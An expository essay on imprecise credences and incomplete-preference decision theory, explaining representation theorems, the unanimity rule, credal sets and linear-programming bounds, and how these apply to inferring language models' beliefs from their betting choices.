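# Imprecise Credences and the Interpretation of AI Choices

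## Credences, choices and the gaps in what AI systems choose

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, measured from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain. An agent's credences make up its credal state. The standard theory, Bayesianism, models a credal state with one probability function, a rule that gives each proposition a single exact number. Many philosophers and statisticians find that too exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of a four-degree rise in global temperature by 2080. If 0.75 seems a reasonable credence, why not 0.75001? Those who share this worry model a credal state with a set of probability functions, and call the credences imprecise when the set has more than one member.

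This issue arises in practice with AI systems such as large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Researchers usually infer what a model believes, if it believes anything, from the answers it gives and the options it picks. A model can take thousands of hypothetical bets in an afternoon, but it will also decline some, respond to others differently on different occasions, and never be offered most possible bets.

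### How a price reveals a credence

Decision theorists describe a choice under uncertainty with a handful of terms. A state is one way the world could be, and a proposition is true in some states and false in the others. An act is an option that leads to a particular outcome in each state. Utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act *f* is the utility of its outcome in each state *s*, weighted by the probability of that state and added up:

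EU(*f*) = Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*))

The theory has the agent take the act with the highest total.

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a proposition R is true and nothing otherwise. Let *p* be the agent's credence in R, and assume that the agent's utility is linear in money. If the agent buys the ticket at price *x*, it gains 1 − *x* if R is true and loses *x* if R is false, so its expected gain is *p*(1 − *x*) − (1 − *p*)*x* = *p* − *x*. If it sells the ticket, it receives *x* now and owes $1 if R is true, so its expected gain is *x* − *p*. An agent with credence 0.45 therefore expects to gain by buying at $0.44 or selling at $0.46. An interpreter can find the agent's credence by raising the price until the agent switches from buying to selling.

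For an agent with one exact credence and utility linear in money, the expected gains from buying and from selling a bet at a given price are the same number with opposite signs. At least one of them is therefore zero or more, so the agent finds at least one side of any such bet acceptable.

This argument depends on the assumption that utility is linear in money. Suppose an agent owns exactly $1, has credence 0.5 in R, and has a utility equal to the square root of its wealth, so that a loss lowers its utility more than an equal gain raises it. Its highest buying price is then about 0.44 and its lowest selling price about 0.56. The agent's credence is exact, yet it refuses both to buy and to sell at every price in between. The gap shrinks as the stake becomes small relative to the agent's wealth. A language model has no wealth in the relevant sense, so linearity is simply a stipulation about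 how it treats the payoffs in a prompt.

The classical theorems of decision theory do not assume anything about money. Frank Ramsey sketched the first in 1926, and Richard Bradley retraces its steps in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*. Ramsey looked for a proposition N that the agent does not care about in itself and thinks exactly as likely to be true as false. The mark of such a proposition is that an agent who prefers A to B is indifferent between "A if N, B if not" and "B if N, A if not". Gambles on N can then be used to measure utility, because an outcome that the agent values the same as "A if N, B if not" must lie halfway between A and B. Credences are derived from these utilities. If the agent is indifferent between C and "A if R, B if not", and does not care about R for its own sake, its credence in R is (*u*(C) − *u*(B)) / (*u*(A) − *u*(B)).

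Leonard Savage worked out a full set of axioms in 1954. Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a shorter route in 1963 by adding prizes with known odds, like those of a roulette wheel, which an agent can compare with a bet on R. Both approaches reach much the same result. Suppose an agent's preferences are coherent, meaning that they contain no cycles and that the choice between two acts depends only on where the acts differ. Suppose they are also complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Then, given some technical conditions and the assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state, the agent chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility under exactly one probability function.

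### Interpreting systems whose insides are in dispute

The phrase "as if" leaves open whether the function describes anything in the agent. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) distinguish mentalists, who take credences to be psychologically real states that help to cause behavior, from behaviorists, who take them to be formal constructs that theorists derive from preferences. According to interpretationism, an agent really does have beliefs and desires, but having them consists in being assigned them by the best interpretation of the agent. The best-known defenders of this view are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Dennett held that any system whose behavior we predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025).

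Interpretationists differ over what the interpreter may use as evidence. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, recalls David Lewis's imaginary case of Karl, in which the interpreter must work out a man's beliefs, desires and meanings, starting with only the physical facts about him. Davidson set the same problem but allowed the interpreter only behavior.

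Researchers have plenty of behavior to study in AI systems. They can put one question to the same model a hundred times, with no memory of the earlier attempts, which nobody can do with a person. But Chalmers calls it highly controversial whether AI systems have minds, and so whether they believe anything. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the methods for finding something belief-like inside the network are too fragile to settle the question, and that behavior has to come first. Interpretationism also requires less than people often suppose. Lederman and Mahowald point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) that the view is compatible with very simple creatures having beliefs,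 and that it does not presuppose consciousness or intelligence.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this idea on nine models. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three settings: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. Each model answered 16 prompts per case. One asked for a numerical probability, two for a rating on a five-step scale, and thirteen for a yes-or-no decision, some of them bets at stated odds. Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single number for each case from some of the model's answers, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and checked whether it predicted the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly between 80% and 95%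 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

That is decent evidence that degrees of belief are a useful way to describe strong models, at least on tasks like these. As Smolin and Wilder say, a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that the models believe anything. The experiment is weaker evidence about imprecise credences, because its design assumes precise ones. The statistical model allows only one number per case, and the decision prompts allowed only yes or no. An AI model for which neither side of a bet was acceptable had no proper way to show it.

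Interpretationism also needs a standard of rationality. As Wilder remarks in an essay on the psychology of language models, any behavior makes sense if the interpreter may assign sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. This worry is more serious when the interpreter may use sets of probability functions as well as single ones, because sets constrain the interpretation less.

### Completeness, indifference and incomparability

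Completeness is the axiom that, of any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes an indifferent agent, who has determined that the two options are equally good, from an undecided agent, who has determined nothing. The undecided agent's condition is called incomparability. It violates completeness because the agent neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them.

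Several choices together can show whether an agent is indifferent between two options or finds them incomparable. The behaviorist objection that choices cannot show this is right only for a single choice, where the interpreter may say that the agent liked whatever it took at least as much as the alternative. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if R is true and another pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and then add a cent to the coin ticket. An agent that was indifferent between the original tickets will now take the coin ticket every time, since the extra cent breaks the tie. An agent that found them incomparable may well still find them incomparable. It could take the plain coin ticket over the R ticket on Monday and the R ticket over the improved coin ticket on Tuesday, which no indifferent agent would do.

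Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a rational agent may have such gaps. Defenders of exact credences regard completeness as an ideal that real agents miss because they lack computing power or self-knowledge. Kaplan thinks it is the wrong ideal. On his view, an agent who has a preference between every two options despite thin evidence is pretending to know more than the evidence supports, and even a perfect reasoner ought to leave some pairs unranked.

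If preferences are incomplete, the classical theorems no longer give an interpreter a single probability function. Aumann, and later Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, proved theorems for incomplete preferences, and these theorems generally yield a set of functions.

### A committee of probability functions

An agent's representor, or credal set, is the set of probability functions that models its credal state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests picturing it as a committee, in which each function gives one member's opinions and the committee as a whole stands for the agent. Suppose three members give R the probabilities 0.2, 0.35 and 0.7. The lower probability of R is the smallest of these values, 0.2, and the upper probability is the largest, 0.7. They give not-R the probabilities 0.8, 0.65 and 0.3. The upper probability of R is always 1 minus the lower probability of not-R,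 here 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

Suppose one coin is known to be fair, while another has an unknown bias and has never been tossed. A Bayesian who has no reason to favor either side will probably give heads a credence of 0.5 for both coins. A representor can distinguish the two cases, since every member gives 0.5 for the fair coin, but the members' values for the other coin may cover the whole range from 0 to 1. Bayesians reply that the difference shows up in how the credences would change with new evidence. After a hundred tosses of the fair coin, one more head changes the credence little, but the first toss of the unknown coin changes it a lot. This difference is real, but it gives no reason to prefer a bet on the fair coin today, as many people do.

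Lower and upper probabilities do not capture everything in a representor. Suppose an urn holds ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and sixty are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing blue ranges from 0 to 2/3, and so does the probability of drawing yellow. In every probability function in the representor, these two probabilities add up to exactly 2/3, but the two intervals alone do not imply this.

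### A price record with holes in it

The following record shows the choices of a hypothetical language model. An interpreter offered it the R ticket, which pays $1 if R is true, and let it buy, sell or decline at various prices.

| Price of the R ticket | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 0.30 and below | buys |
| 0.40 | declines to buy and declines to sell |
| 0.50 | declines to buy and declines to sell |
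| 0.60 and above | sells |

How to read these four lines is disputed, and they may reflect the interpreter's ignorance more than the model's state. They are fairly typical as raw data, because the choices that interpreters collect from AI systems tend to have three sorts of gap.

The most obvious kind of gap is refusal, as at 0.40 and 0.50. Refusals are easy to miss in published experiments because researchers often remove answers that their software cannot read. Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if they could parse all 16 answers to it. They kept every case for GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in their comparison, but only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. These percentages do not separate refusals from badly formatted answers.

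Inconsistency is a different kind of gap, because the interpreter has several conflicting answers. Keeling and Street describe a model that, asked a hundred times who directed *Fight Club*, names David Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times. Some researchers would infer a credence of about 0.4 in Fincher, treating the spread of answers as a measure of confidence. Wording can also change a model's answers. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief before acting when the prompt presented the action as a bet, even though the payoffs were the same as in the other versions.

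Other gaps arise because nobody asked the relevant question. The price record has no entry between 0.30 and 0.40, or between 0.50 and 0.60. Smolin and Wilder's bets had break-even points at 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%, so if a model accepts all of them, the bets alone cannot distinguish a credence of 0.4 from one of 0.9. Their prompt for a numerical probability can distinguish the two, provided the model's stated number matches the credence it acts on.

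If the hypothetical model's answers covered every price and were consistent, the classical theorems would give the interpreter one probability function, which would largely settle how to interpret the model. The record above does not meet both conditions, which raises the question of whether such a system has imprecise credences.

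## How incomplete preferences yield a set of probability functions

An interpreter can still derive something from an agent's incomplete preferences, but the result depends on why they are incomplete. An agent may have no preference between two acts because it is unsure how likely the states are, or because it cannot compare the prizes. The earliest theorem dealt with incomparable prizes.

### Aumann's one-way result

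John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived utility in the 1940s from preferences between lotteries with known odds. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a parallel theory for an agent that cannot compare every pair of lotteries. He kept transitivity, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. He also kept independence, so an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and any third lottery to a coin toss between B and that same lottery. Finally, he assumed a continuity condition, which rules out infinitely strong preferences. From these assumptions he derived a utility function that gives A a higher expected utility than B whenever the agent prefers A to B.

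A single utility function ranks every pair of lotteries, including pairs that the agent leaves unranked, because any two numbers stand in some order. *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) gives a simple example. An agent prefers the best prize to a middle prize and the middle prize to the worst, but has no preference between the middle prize and any gamble between the best and the worst. If the worst prize has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, any value strictly between 0 and 1 for the middle prize agrees with all of the agent's preferences. A value of 0.7 ranks the middle prize above a 50% chance of the best one, and a value of 0.2 ranks it below, but the agent has neither preference. An interpreter who has only one of these functions can't tell which of its rankings are the agent's own preferences.

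The whole set of agreeing functions does not have this problem. The agent prefers A to B exactly when A has the higher expected utility for every value between 0 and 1, so the interpreter can recover the set and the preferences from each other. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) credits Aumann, and later Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, with the model in which probabilities are exact and utilities form a set.

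The example also shows why theories of incomplete preference need a new continuity axiom. The standard axiom requires some gamble with a tiny chance of the best prize and a large chance of the worst to be worse than the middle prize. The agent above violates this, even though a set of utilities describes its preferences exactly. Seidenfeld and colleagues instead state their axiom in terms of limits. Suppose the lotteries A₁, A₂, … converge to A and B₁, B₂, … converge to B. If the agent prefers each Bₙ to Aₙ, and prefers C to B, then it must prefer C to A.

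In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated and added conditions that repair it. Yakar Kannai had shown in 1963 that the argument for an agreeing utility fails when there are infinitely many prizes, and he strengthened the continuity condition to fix it. A limit to finitely many prizes is acceptable for interpreting AI systems, since no experiment offers infinitely many. The more serious limit is that Aumann's theorem concerns only tastes, because its lotteries have known odds and credences play no role.

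### Bewley's unanimity rule

Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory*, which circulated in 1986 and was published in 2002, deals with gaps in belief. It drops completeness from the theory of Anscombe and Aumann, in which the agent has to judge how likely the states are. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who, as Bewley explains, called a quantity risky if its probability distribution is known and uncertain if it is not.

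Bewley's agent has one utility function *u* and a set *P* of probability functions. It prefers act *f* to act *g* exactly when

Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)) > Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*g*(*s*)) for every *p* in *P*.

This is the unanimity rule. If *P* has one member, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility. If *P* has more, two acts can be incomparable because *f* has higher expected utility under one member and *g* has higher expected utility under another.

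Suppose the hypothetical language model from the price record, which buys the R ticket at $0.30 or less and sells it at $0.60 or more, has a representor containing every probability for R from 0.30 to 0.60 and utility linear in money. Buying at $0.25 has an expected gain of $0.05 to $0.35, depending on which probability in that range is used, so the model prefers buying to doing nothing. At $0.45, the expected result of either buying or selling ranges from a $0.15 loss to a $0.15 gain, so the model has no preference among buying, selling and doing neither.

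The unanimity rule describes an agent's preferences but not what the agent does when it has none, so Bewley adds an assumption he calls inertia. The agent has a status quo and accepts an alternative only if it prefers that alternative. Under inertia, a model that does not own the R ticket declines to buy it at $0.45, and a model that owns the ticket declines to sell it at the same price. An investor's obvious status quo is the portfolio she already holds. A language model has a status quo only if the prompt supplies one, so an experimenter who wants to explain refusals by inertia has to specify it in the prompt.

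### Why the favored differences form a cone

The theorem behind the unanimity rule has a geometric proof when there are finitely many states. Assume that the interpreter knows the agent's utilities and has converted every payoff into them. An act is then a list of numbers, one for each state. If the agent likes *f* at least as much as *g*, call the list *f* − *g*, calculated state by state, a favored difference.

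The agent's attitude to *f* and *g* depends only on their difference. Suppose *f* − *g* equals *f*′ − *g*′, and the agent likes *f* at least as much as *g*. By independence, it likes a coin toss between *f* and *g*′ at least as much as one between *g* and *g*′. Because the differences are equal, a toss between *f* and *g*′ has the same expected payoff in each state as a toss between *g* and *f*′. The agent therefore likes a toss between *g* and *f*′ at least as much as one between *g* and *g*′. Independence also works in reverse, so we can remove the common part *g*, and the agent likes *f*′ at least as much as *g*′.

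Favored differences remain favored when they are multiplied by a positive number or added together, so they form a convex cone. Mixing *f* and *g* equally with a common third act halves their difference without changing the preference. Other mixtures shrink the difference by other factors, and removing a common part enlarges it. If *d* and *e* are both favored, independence applied twice, together with transitivity, makes half of *d* + *e* favored, and scaling then makes *d* + *e* favored too. The cone contains every list with no negative entries, because an agent likes an act at least as much as any other that never has a higher payoff. Continuity makes the cone closed, so it includes its boundary.

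The probability functions now come from the cone. Let *P* contain every probability function *p* that gives each favored difference an expected value of zero or more:

Σ *p*(*s*) · *d*(*s*) ≥ 0 for every favored difference *d*.

Each inequality rules out the probability functions on one side of a flat boundary. The set of functions that satisfy all the inequalities is closed and convex, so it contains every weighted average of its members.

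By definition, every member of *P* approves of every favored difference. The proof must also show that *P* approves unanimously of nothing else, and for this it uses a standard fact about closed convex cones. If *d* lies outside the cone, some flat surface through the origin has the whole cone on one side and *d* strictly on the other. The equation of that surface has one coefficient for each state, and none can be negative because the cone contains every list with no negative entries. Dividing the coefficients by their sum gives a probability function. This function assigns every favored difference an expected value of at least zero, so it belongs to *P*, but it assigns *d* a negative expected value. So for any difference that the agent does not favor, at least one member of *P* objects.

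Nau proves a more general version in which the utilities are unknown as well. His lists have an entry for each combination of a state and a prize, and the dual set consists of functions that assign an expected utility to each combination.

With two states, the whole construction can be drawn as a graph, with the agent's gain if R is true on the horizontal axis and its gain if R is false on the vertical axis. Each bet is then a point: buying the R ticket at $0.30 is (0.70, −0.30), and selling it at $0.60 is (−0.40, 0.60). An agent with an exact credence *p* in R is indifferent to the bets on the line *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = 0, which passes through the origin. It accepts every bet above the line and would take the other side of every bet below it.

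The hypothetical model has two such lines, for *p* = 0.30 and *p* = 0.60, which cross at the origin. The cone is the wedge above both lines. The wedge below both contains the bets that the model would prefer to take the other side of. The left and right wedges are each above one line and below the other, and the model has no preference between taking a bet in them and doing nothing.

| Gain if R is true | Gain if R is false | Expected gain at 0.30 | Expected gain at 0.60 | The model's preference |
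|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 0.20 | 1.40 | accepting |
| 3 | −2 | −0.50 | 1.00 | none |
| −3 | 2 | 0.50 | −1.00 | none |
| 1 | −2 | −1.10 | −0.20 | the other side |

An interpreter can predict the preference in the top row without asking about it, because the bet (3, −1) is the same as buying 14/3 of an R ticket at $0.30 and selling 2/3 of one at $0.60, and the model accepts both.

As the agent acquires more preferences, the cone widens and *P* shrinks. When preferences are complete, the cone fills half of the space, the two lines coincide, the side wedges vanish and *P* contains a single probability function. This special case is the classical result.

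### Horse lotteries and pairs of probability and utility

The cone argument for credences assumed that the interpreter already knew the utilities. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane set out to derive both credences and utilities from preferences. They use Anscombe and Aumann's horse lotteries, which assign to each state a lottery with known odds. Their example gives a 50–50 chance of $10 or $20 if the Republicans win the next presidential election, and a 25% chance of $5 and a 75% chance of $10 if they don't. The election corresponds to the horse race, and the agent has to judge its odds.

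Their basic notion is strict preference, liking one act more than another. They assume that it is a strict partial order, meaning that it is transitive and no act is preferred to itself. They add independence and the continuity condition stated in terms of limits. These axioms do not require the agent to rank any particular pair of acts.

The proof fills the gaps in the agent's preferences one at a time. When the existing preferences don't settle an act's utility, Seidenfeld and colleagues compute the range of values those preferences allow, choose one, and check that the enlarged set of preferences still satisfies the axioms. They continue until they have ranked all the simple lotteries, those with finitely many possible prizes. Each way of completing the ranking corresponds to one utility function over acts, and together these functions represent the original preferences. Each member of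 a representor can therefore be thought of as a coherent agent that the incomplete agent could become by completing its preferences.

Each completed ranking must still be split into a probability function and a utility function for prizes. This requires further axioms to keep a prize's value the same in every state. Even with these axioms, Seidenfeld and colleagues guarantee only that a prize's utility can be made as close to constant across states as one likes.

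The resulting set of pairs need not include any compromise between its members. Suppose two Bayesians have different credences and different utilities, but agree that one particular prize is better than another. Seidenfeld and colleagues find that the only probability-utility pairs that match all the strict preferences they share are the two Bayesians' own pairs.

In one of the paper's examples, one Bayesian gives R a probability of 0.1 and the middle prize a utility of 0.1, while the other gives them 0.3 and 0.4. Suppose both compare two horse lotteries. If R is true, *F* gives a 50% chance of the middle prize and a 22.5% chance of the best prize. If R is false, *F* gives a 2.5% chance of the best prize. *G* gives a 50% chance of the middle prize if R is false. In both lotteries, the remaining probability goes to the worst prize, which has utility 0.

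| Probability of R | Utility of the middle prize | Expected utility of *F* | Expected utility of *G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.145 | 0.140 |
| 0.2 (average) | 0.25 (average) | 0.090 | 0.100 |

Both Bayesians prefer *F*, but an agent with the average of their probabilities and the average of their utilities prefers *G*. An interpreter who averages credences and utilities separately can therefore attribute to an agent a preference that contradicts every probability-utility pair that fits the agent. This could not happen if the two Bayesians had the same utilities, because any average of their credences would then preserve their shared preferences.

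### Incomplete beliefs and incomplete tastes

An AI coding assistant may have no preference between making a program faster and making it easier to read, even when it is certain that either change will work. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls this indecisiveness in tastes. It is best represented by one probability function with many utility functions, not by a set of probability functions. The assistant may also have no preference between two ways of making the program faster because it doesn't know which will succeed. The paper calls this indecisiveness in beliefs, and Bewley's model represents it appropriately with a set of probability functions.

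Two kinds of comparison help an interpreter tell incomplete beliefs from incomplete tastes. If the prize from each option does not depend on the state, beliefs are irrelevant, so any incomparability must come from tastes. If the options are bets that can give only the best prize or the worst, with utilities set at 1 and 0, each bet's expected utility is its probability of winning, so any incomparability must come from beliefs. Nau uses bets of the second kind to define the lower probability of an event as the largest *p* for which the agent likes a bet that gives the best prize if the event occurs at least as much as a bet that gives it with probability *p*.

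When both beliefs and tastes are incomplete, theorists have to decide which probability functions to pair with which utility functions. One option is to pair every probability function with every utility function. Nau notes that this keeps information about beliefs separate from information about values and is natural when an analyst assesses the two independently, but he finds no compelling axiomatic basis for it. Seidenfeld and colleagues instead allow particular probabilities to go with particular utilities, much as different people each have their own beliefs and tastes. Galaabaatar and Karni also work with sets of probabilities and utilities together, and their theory includes incomplete beliefs with exact tastes, and exact beliefs with incomplete tastes, as special cases.

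Incompleteness also weakens the axiom that a prize's value is the same in every state. The usual axiom transfers a preference between two fixed lotteries from one event to another, but an agent with large gaps in its preferences may have very few to transfer. Nau gives an example with three states and three prizes. Under the usual axioms, the agent's preferences guarantee only that a certain lottery has an expected utility of at least 0.5, but every probability-utility pair that fits those preferences gives it at least 0.564. He proposes a stronger axiom that removes this discrepancy, so that the convex set generated by the fitting pairs represents the preferences exactly. Without it, bounds on an AI system's attitudes computed from the cone alone can be too wide. Searching the fitting pairs directly is safer but harder, because they need not form a convex set.

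### What the preferences fix and what they leave open

Suppose there are finitely many states, the utility function is known and the same in every state, and the interpreter knows all the agent's weak preferences, meaning every case in which the agent likes one act at least as much as another. If these preferences satisfy the axioms, exactly one closed convex set of probability functions represents them under the unanimity rule. Comparisons between two acts can't give a stronger uniqueness result.

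The agent's committee may not have exactly those members. A committee with only two members, who give R the probabilities 0.30 and 0.60, has the same weak preferences as a committee with every value in between. Expected utility changes linearly with the probability, so an act that is at least as good at both ends is at least as good everywhere between them. So we can't tell from pairwise choices whether an agent is torn between two rival hypotheses or has a smooth range of opinion. Seidenfeld and colleagues handle this kind of ambiguity by convention, using the largest convex set that fits.

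Whether the endpoints belong to the set depends on strict preferences. Suppose an agent prefers a bet that wins a prize if E occurs to a 60% chance of the same prize, but has no preference between the bet and any greater chance. The set then contains the probabilities above 0.6 but not 0.6. If the agent prefers the bet only to chances below 60%, the set includes 0.6. Seidenfeld and colleagues can distinguish the two cases, so their sets need not be closed. An earlier theory by Girón and Ríos starts from weak preference and cannot distinguish them. The difference matters little in practice for AI systems, since detecting it would take an infinite series of prompts with ever smaller differences in chance.

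Offering three or more options at once can reveal more about an agent's set of probabilities than offering two. *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, studies agents that regard an option as acceptable when at least one probability function in their set ranks it top. It shows that choices from menus distinguish any two different sets of probabilities. For example, offer an agent a ticket that pays $1 if R is true, a ticket that pays $1 if R is false, and $0.52 for certain. The ticket against R is best if R has a probability of 0.30, and the ticket on R is best if it has a probability of 0.60. An agent whose set contains only these two probabilities never regards the $0.52 as acceptable. An agent whose set also includes 0.50 does, because at that probability each ticket is worth only $0.50. Neither agent would have a preference if offered only two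 of the three options.

If the utility function is unknown, incomplete preferences may not yield even a closed convex set of probability functions, as the case of the two Bayesians shows. The set's uniqueness also depends on assuming that prizes have the same value in every state, which choices alone cannot confirm.

### From preferences to acceptable gambles

Other researchers derived sets of probabilities without using comparisons between acts. Bruno de Finetti interpreted an expected value as a person's fair price for a gamble, and derived probability from the requirement that these prices be consistent. Later researchers relaxed his assumption that every gamble has a single fair price. Peter Williams considered only which gambles a person would accept, and Peter Walley developed this approach into a general theory of imprecise probability.

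A gamble assigns each state a gain or loss on a linear utility scale. An agent's set of desirable gambles is coherent if it contains every gamble with a gain in some state and a loss in none, excludes the gamble that is zero in every state, and is closed under addition and multiplication by positive numbers. The cone of favored differences has the same properties, except at the boundary. In *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, Zaffalon and Miranda (2015) prove that the two structures are equivalent for horse lotteries under two conditions.

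One condition is that there is a worst act, to which the agent prefers every other act. The other is that gambles may pay in several kinds of prize at once. For example, with two states and three prizes, each horse lottery consists of six probabilities, three for each state. Since the three always add up to 1, the interpreter can drop the probability of the worst prize without losing information, which leaves four numbers. The difference between two horse lotteries is then a list of four gains and losses, one for each combination of a state and a remaining prize. This list is a gamble that pays in two kinds of prize. Adding the worst prize back turns a coherent set of such gambles into coherent preferences again.

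Zaffalon and Miranda argue that acceptance should replace preference as the basic notion, partly because sets of gambles can express more than sets of probability functions. Suppose an agent gives the first of three states a probability of 1. A gamble that pays nothing in the first state, 1 in the second and −1 in the third has an expected value of zero. The agent might accept it because it thinks the second state is more likely than the third if the first turns out to be false. Another agent with the same probability function might not accept it, because that function doesn't determine what to believe if the first state is false. The two agents would then have different sets of desirable gambles.

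The approach can also represent an agent that accepts only gambles that cannot lose. Zaffalon and Miranda point out that such an agent violates the traditional continuity axiom, as did the agent that could not place the middle prize, and they weaken the axiom to allow it. The corresponding representor contains every probability function. An interpreter would assign this representor to an AI system that refused every bet it could lose, if the interpreter treated each refusal as the absence of a preference. Acceptance is also closer to the data in most experiments on AI systems, because a prompt often offers a single bet and asks for a yes or a no. A drawback is that the approach assumes a linear utility scale.

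### Where the choices of AI systems may not fit

All of these theorems drop completeness but still require preferences to satisfy the other axioms. Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The differences A − B, B − C and C − A add up to zero in every state, so their expected values also add up to zero under any probability function and can't all be positive. The interpreter's set of probability functions is therefore empty, and imprecise credences can't explain the cycle as long as each choice expresses a strict preference.

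Violations of independence can have the same effect. Daniel Ellsberg's urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". For a prize of utility 1, the first preference favors the difference (1, −1, 0) across red, blue and yellow, and the second favors its opposite, (−1, 1, 0). No probability function gives both a positive expected value. Ellsberg's urn is a standard motivation for sets of probabilities, yet an agent that follows the unanimity rule, with the full range of probabilities for blue, has neither preference, because some members of its representor make blue likelier than red and others make it less likely. Theorists who use sets to explain the popular choices, whether in people or in a language model, therefore need a different decision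 rule and a different theorem.

The theorems also need preferences over a very large collection of acts, because horse lotteries include every way of assigning lotteries to states and the cone argument can use any of them. Most agents never consider more than a few. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, treat this as one reason to allow incomplete preferences, and some of their theorems need only a finite set of choices. They replace independence with a condition they call cancellation. In its simplest form, it concerns two lists that contain the same choices in a different order, such as *a*, *b*, *c* and *b*, *c*, *a*. If the agent likes *a* at least as much as *b*, and *b* at least as much as *c*, it must like *a* at least as much as *c*, which is transitivity. A stronger form compares the lists' results in each state. It implies that when two acts have the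 same result in a state, that result cannot affect the preference between them. With a suitable version of cancellation, Blume and colleagues obtain a set of probabilities and utilities for incomplete preferences.

Their larger departure is to redefine acts, which the classical theorems treat as functions from states to outcomes. Blume and colleagues observe that real choices come as descriptions, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", and that people construct the states and outcomes while deliberating. In their theory, an agent chooses between small programs built from basic actions and instructions of the form "if this test holds, do *a*, otherwise do *b*". The theorem then supplies the states and outcomes along with the probabilities and utilities. This fits language models unusually well, since a prompt contains only a description.

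Blume and colleagues' main example comes from an experiment by McNeil and colleagues on the treatment of lung cancer. When the results of surgery and radiation were described by how many of 100 patients survive, 18% of participants preferred radiation. When the same results were described by how many die, 44% did. If acts are functions from states to outcomes, both descriptions present the same pair of acts, and anyone whose preference switches with the description has contradicted herself. Blume and colleagues instead treat "68 are alive after a year" and "32 are dead after a year" as separate tests. An agent treats these tests as equivalent only if its theory of the world links them, and an agent whose theory doesn't can switch and still satisfy all of their axioms.

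The same approach could apply to Smolin and Wilder's weaker models, which were more reluctant to act when a prompt mentioned a bet. An interpreter can count their behavior as a violation of the axioms, or can assign each model states in which the two wordings describe different situations. The second option may make a model coherent, but it changes what the model's credences are about. Its credence that 68 patients are alive and its credence that 32 are dead become separate quantities, and a bet on one no longer constrains the other. The interpreter therefore needs evidence about which descriptions a model treats as equivalent before combining its answers to differently worded prompts into one set of probability functions.

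## Bounding an AI system's credences from a finite set of choices

The theorems about incomplete preferences use infinitely many preferences, but an interpreter may have only a few hundred answers from an AI system. Even if all the answers concern the same states, they will rarely single out one probability function, though they can rule out many. Econometricians call this partial identification. The identified set contains every probability function that fits the choices so far and the interpreter's assumptions.

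### Three choices and a triangle

Suppose exactly one of three states will occur, and let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be a system's credences in them. The interpreter assumes that the system's utility is linear in money and observes three choices involving tickets that each pay $1 if they win.

| Choice | What it implies |
|---|---|
| buys a ticket on state 1 at $0.20 | p₁ ≥ 0.2 |
| sells a ticket on "1 or 2" at $0.70 | p₁ + p₂ ≤ 0.7, so p₃ ≥ 0.3 |
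| prefers a ticket on state 2 to a ticket on state 3 | p₂ ≥ p₃ |

Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so any choice between two acts with known payoffs gives a linear inequality. The probability functions that satisfy all three inequalities form a triangle with corners (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). At each corner, two of the inequalities hold with equality. At the second corner, for example, p₁ = 0.2 and p₃ = 0.3, so p₂ = 0.5.

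If the system has one exact credence function, that function lies in the triangle. If it has a representor and follows the unanimity rule, the whole representor lies in the triangle. Whether the triangle describes the system or only the interpreter's information is a separate question.

With more than three or four states, nobody can draw the region, but a linear program can still find its limits. A linear program makes a linear quantity as small or as large as possible while respecting a list of linear constraints. To find the lower probability of state 1, the interpreter solves:

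minimize p₁, subject to p₁ ≥ 0.2, p₃ ≥ 0.3, p₂ ≥ p₃, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1, and no probability below 0.

Under these constraints, the minimum of p₁ is 0.2 and the maximum is 0.4. The same procedure gives 0.3 to 0.5 for state 2 and 0.3 to 0.4 for state 3. These bounds are sharp in the sense used in *Partial identification via conditional linear programs* (2025). For each bound, some function that satisfies the constraints attains it, so the same choices and assumptions can't justify a tighter one.

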